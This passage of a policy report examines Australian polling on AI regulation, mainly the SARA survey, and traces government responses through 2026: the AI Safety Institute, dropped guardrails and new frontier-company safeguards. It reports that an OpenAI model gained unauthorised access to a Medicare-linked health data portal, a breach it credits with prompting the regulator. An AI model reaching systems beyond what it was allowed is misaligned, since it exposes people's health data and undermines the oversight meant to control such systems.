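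The Tech Policy Design Institute, a think tank in Canberra, came closest to SARA's regulator result. Its survey of more than 2,300 Australians found 85% in favour of government oversight, as Lagonsin reported in *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (2026). It also found that 49% preferred sector-specific rules, with or without a general AI Act, over a single standalone law. For comparison with SARA, it would help to split that 49%, because people who want only sector rules might be content with the health and financial regulators, while people who also want a general Act might expect a dedicated AI regulator to enforce it.

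Only 38% of SafeAI's respondents said government should be *most* responsible for managing AI's risks, and 27% said technology companies should. This is consistent with the large majorities for oversight, since people can want oversight of companies and still hold the companies mainly responsible. The answers don't show much faith in the companies either, since 62% of respondents thought they were probably pursuing profit at any cost.

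SafeAI also covered the government's AI Safety Institute, which the published 2024 SARA results do not. Only 9% of respondents had heard of the Institute or the National AI Plan. After reading a short, rather favourable description, 57% thought the Institute would be effective, but just 12% thought it would be very effective. This approval is mild and well below the support for regulation.

Noetel argues that regulation would help adoption because distrust holds people back more than rules do. Survey results partly support this. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 83% of Australians would be more willing to trust AI if there were assurances such as monitoring, and in the Tech Policy Design Institute's survey, 70% would use AI more under strong rules. But these are intentions, and current behaviour supports the argument less. Half of Australians use AI regularly and only 36% are willing to trust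 it, so at least 14% (50 − 36) regularly use AI without being willing to trust it. Rules might make those people more comfortable without increasing their use.

### Catastrophe is not everyone's first concern

The other polls' results match SARA's much less closely on what regulation is for. In 2024, SARA's respondents most often chose preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes as a priority for government. The Tech Policy Design Institute's respondents put privacy and control of personal data, jobs and workers' rights, and misinformation at the top. When SafeAI asked people to name AI's biggest risk in their own words, 22% mentioned jobs, 15% misinformation, 15% privacy, 11% crime, and 10% loss of control, which included fears of takeover or catastrophic error.

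SafeAI also showed respondents a list of 17 concerns. The risk of AI "becoming conscious, and surpassing our ability to control it" ranked second to last, though a large majority (68%) were very or moderately concerned about it. The wording may have lowered that figure, because a person can fear losing control of AI without thinking it will become conscious. Roy Morgan found that 25% of Australians saw a risk of human extinction from AI within twenty years, up from 20% in 2023, so this fear may be growing.

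The breadth of SARA's top option probably explains part of the difference. The rest may come from SARA's list and the questions before it, which may have led respondents toward that option. Other polls give much stronger support to the claim that Australians want AI regulated than to the claim that catastrophe is their main reason for wanting it.

### Making people choose between designs

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a survey experiment to examine in more detail what kind of regulation people prefer. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. The survey did not include Australia, so the results are only an indirect guide to Australian opinion.

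The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice. Respondents read about both the benefits and the risks of AI before each set of pairs, which makes it harder to argue that the questionnaire produced the results by frightening people.

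Safety won, but less overwhelmingly than in SARA. Proposals that aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% to 44%. That understates the preference a little, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, and such pairs always average 50%. If the 56% includes them, the share who chose safety when the aims differed is

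(0.56 − 0.43 × 0.50) ÷ 0.57 = 61%

compared with 72% in SARA's direct question. The gap may reflect the countries, since the preference for safety was weak in India and not statistically significant in China. It may also be that people give up some safety when a proposal has other features they like.

Who makes the rules mattered much less. Respondents favoured governments over technology firms by only about 3 points, and international rules over national ones by about the same. In the workplace, they had no clear preference between governments and firms. SARA found majorities in 2024 for a regulator and for Australian leadership abroad, but people may readily agree to both and still care more about what the rules achieve.

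Lundgren and Tallberg also asked respondents three factual questions about AI and found that those who knew more were more supportive of regulation. The Tech Policy Design Institute found the same in Australia, where people who broadly understood AI were 39% more likely to favour regulation than those who knew little or nothing about it. Ignorance of AI is therefore a poor explanation for support for regulation.

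Like the polls, the experiment did not measure how much innovation people would give up for safety, because none of its proposals specified an amount. Of the seven countries, the United Kingdom is probably the most like Australia in law and politics, and British respondents preferred safety, government authority and international rules.

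## How the findings were used and what government did

Advocates used SARA mainly to argue for an AI safety institute, although its best-known finding on governance was public support for a regulator. The federal government announced an institute in November 2025, and a week later it published a plan that left out the mandatory guardrails it had proposed in 2024. It promised a regulator in November 2026, after an OpenAI model got into a government health data portal without permission. The government did not cite SARA as a reason for any of these decisions.

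### Who cited the survey

In March 2024, the month Noetel and colleagues published their article, the Senate set up a committee to examine the adoption of AI. Good Ancestors' submission described public opinion, then focused on how Australia could set up an institute to evaluate advanced systems, research their safety and work with other countries. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* lists a representative survey of Australians' perceptions of AI risk, evidently SARA, among its key resources.

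Greg Sadler, who runs the charity Good Ancestors, gave evidence to the committee on 16 August 2024. He is also the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, a campaign that Good Ancestors coordinates. The campaign's press release about the hearing, *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, publicised a joint submission from more than 40 experts. The release cited the University of Queensland's finding that 80% of Australians saw AI risk as a global priority, and added that "most respondents" wanted the government to focus on preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. That goes further than the researchers did in their summaries, where they ranked this option first but did not say that a majority picked it. The release did not mention the 86% who wanted a regulator.

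At least one senator, David Pocock, took up the advocates' evidence. After hearing what Canada and Britain spend on their institutes, he said that it seemed "very doable", and he cited Sadler in the *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* that accompany the committee's final report. A Microsoft policy lead also spoke in favour of an institute, which is perhaps unsurprising because a body without enforcement powers places little burden on a company.

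The 2025 *Australian AI Policy White Paper* printed the survey's finding of 86% support for a new AI regulatory body above a list of actions for that year. The list began with an institute and included an AI Act, but it did not include a new regulatory body, unless the Act was meant to create one.

Saeri joined the campaign days before the May 2025 federal election. In Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said that the new Melbourne and KPMG survey was consistent with "what we've known since at least 2020", that Australians want stronger safeguards. The 2020 date must come from a source other than SARA, whose first wave was in 2024. The same release scored the parties on whether they supported an institute and an AI Act. The Greens and three small parties backed both, while neither Labor, which won the election, nor the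 Coalition took a clear position.

All of these uses came through one charity and its campaign. They are good evidence that advocates found SARA useful, but they only weakly suggest that the survey reached anyone else.

### Mandatory guardrails, proposed and dropped

In September 2024 the government seemed close to legislating. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) opened a four-week consultation on a paper proposing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. "Australians want stronger protections on AI, we've heard that, we've listened," Husic said. He did not name a survey in that statement, and he may have been referring to submissions to the 2023 consultation.

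Option 3 in the paper was a new AI Act covering the whole economy. The Senate committee recommended it that November in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), and asked the government to explicitly name general-purpose models, such as large language models, as high-risk. This request was important for frontier models because rules based only on intended use could miss them. A hospital's diagnostic system has an obvious high-risk use, but a general-purpose model can be used to write a shopping list or help plan a cyber attack.

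The committee's two Coalition members, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, partly disagreed. In their *Dissenting report*, they did not necessarily oppose an AI Act, but wanted one only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They argued that such an Act would inevitably hurt productivity when growth was already close to zero. They also called the government's inaction a disgrace, and quoted its admission that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI before it happened. These positions are compatible, but the admission suggests that an AI Act was closer to being needed than the senators implied.

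On 2 December 2025 the government published its National AI Plan, which relied on existing laws and contained none of the mandatory rules for high-risk AI. The Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025) quotes academics who disagreed about whether this was wise. Javaan Chahl, a professor of sensor systems, thought it almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor, welcomed the approach of looking for gaps in existing law before adding to it. Joseph Davis, a computer scientist, thought the plan was weakest on known and emerging risks.

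The government's reasons for changing course are less certain. In *Government light touch regulation*, Fiona Macdonald points to pressure from business groups and weak regulation in allied countries such as the United States and Britain. This is plausible, but Macdonald is a critic of the decision, and the government explains it differently.

### The case for existing law

The Australian Government (2026) tabled its reply to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the committee reported. It answered the recommendations in themed groups, without accepting or rejecting the proposed AI Act outright. The government argued that Australia already had strong protections in areas such as privacy, consumer law, workplace safety and discrimination, and that these should remain the basis for dealing with AI. It accepted that regulation had to keep up with fast-changing technology,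 and said it was considering where new frontier capabilities would need further action.

The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had made a similar case. In Noetel's summary, the Commission argued that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort" because badly designed rules could slow innovation and waste AI's productivity gains. Noetel agrees that this logic makes sense, but argues that distrust, rather than over-regulation, holds back adoption. In SARA's 2025 wave, 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Asked what stops people using AI, 57% chose privacy concerns and 32% said they did not trust the companies that make it.

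These figures only partly address the Commission's concern. They describe what puts off users, but the Commission is also worried about the businesses that build AI or put it into products. A survey of the public would not capture a company that cancels a product because of compliance costs. Existing law also already covers the most common barrier, privacy. The government was revising the Privacy Act at the time, so someone could accept Noetel's 57% and still conclude that Australia needs better privacy law instead of an AI Act.

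Noetel's stronger argument, which doesn't depend on adoption, is that autonomous systems able to pursue goals create risks that consumer laws were never designed for. If he is right, existing law leaves a gap even if every regulator does its job well. By the Coalition senators' own test, such a gap would justify new legislation.

### An institute inside the department

The government announced the AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Australian Government announced establishment of Australian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). In a release, the industry minister presented it as a way to reinforce public confidence in AI and in the institutions that govern it (Ayres, 2025). Its budget is A$29.8 million over four years, a little over a dollar per Australian in total.

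The Australian Government said the Institute, which tests frontier models and advises ministers and regulators, "will not be a regulator". Macdonald adds that it is not a statutory body, meaning that no Act of Parliament established it. It is part of the industry department, so a later minister could shrink or reorganise it without Parliament's approval.

The Institute started slowly. It was due to begin work in early 2026, but in July IDM's *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* still described its general manager's appointment as recent. The Institute's *About us* says it now has in-house technical specialists and works with CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security. Australia has taken part in joint international tests of how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud.

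The Institute also works with frontier laboratories under memorandums of understanding. These usually have no legal force, so a laboratory could probably refuse to share a model, whereas a regulator like the TGA could insist on seeing it.

### A regulator after all

Policy began to move again in July 2026, when Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced an Office of AI in the prime minister's department and a set of Australian Standards for AI, which they expected to legislate early in 2027, in *AI in Australia's interests*. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called this a significant policy change. The change was significant mostly for data centres, which would have to pay for new power supply and use water efficiently, and for artists, who would control whether companies train AI on their work.

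On 20 August both houses of Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, as Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) reported in *From patchwork to playbook*. In September OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. The breach soon dominated the committee's work.

The committee wrote to the prime minister on 12 October with early advice. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would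 support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the committee's letter.

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and a regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the regulator would be able to enforce significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

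This is much closer than the Institute to what 86% of Australians supported in 2024, but it doesn't fully match it. The duties reported in November include outside evaluation, but not approval before release like the TGA's. They also apply only to frontier companies, so an employer using a cheap, biased hiring tool would still answer only to existing regulators.

The breach is the best-documented cause of the measures. Lexie White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes them as the government's response to it. The breach also exposed a gap of the kind Noetel had described, since the public learned of the June incident only in September and the review recommended considering a legal duty to report. Public opinion may have made the decision easier, but large majorities had also favoured regulation in 2024 and 2025, when the government was moving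 away from mandatory rules.

### Liability, cooperation abroad and limits on development

The joint committee delivered its final report in November 2026, with more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee supported an AI Safety Regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. None of its recommendations was law yet. At the start of December, the measures in SARA's 2024 wave stood roughly as follows.

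| Measure in SARA | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI regulator | Promised for frontier companies, awaiting legislation |
| Safety audits before release | Independent evaluation promised, with no reported power to block a release |
| Company liability | No general AI liability law announced |
| Leadership abroad | Joint testing and scientific cooperation |
| Six-month pause | Not adopted |

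The Digital Duty of Care is the government measure closest to SARA's liability option. In July 2026 the Attorney-General's Department listed it among the government's AI safety priorities, as a law that would make AI companies build in safety and act against potential harm. The bill was in Parliament by November, when the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) described provisions on risk assessments, seriously harmful material and protections for children. These are mainly duties to prevent harm online. SARA's option was broader, because making companies liable for harm could also cover a faulty medical program or a lost job application, and could give the injured person compensation, which penalties paid to the government do not.

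Australia has done more on international cooperation, though mostly on science. It signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024 and was a founding member of the international network of safety institutes. Its experts also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. But the Australian Government says this work is partly meant to reduce regulatory friction for industry, which is a more modest aim than leading an effort to regulate AI's development. The government has announced nothing close to the treaty proposed in the white paper, which could cap AI capabilities.

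The government has not adopted a pause of any length. Instead, the July standards were meant to speed up approvals for data centres and AI training. The joint committee's final report also supports frontier training in Australia, subject to conditions, as Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported. Those conditions would not apply to models trained abroad, but the safeguards promised in November would cover any frontier company operating in Australia.
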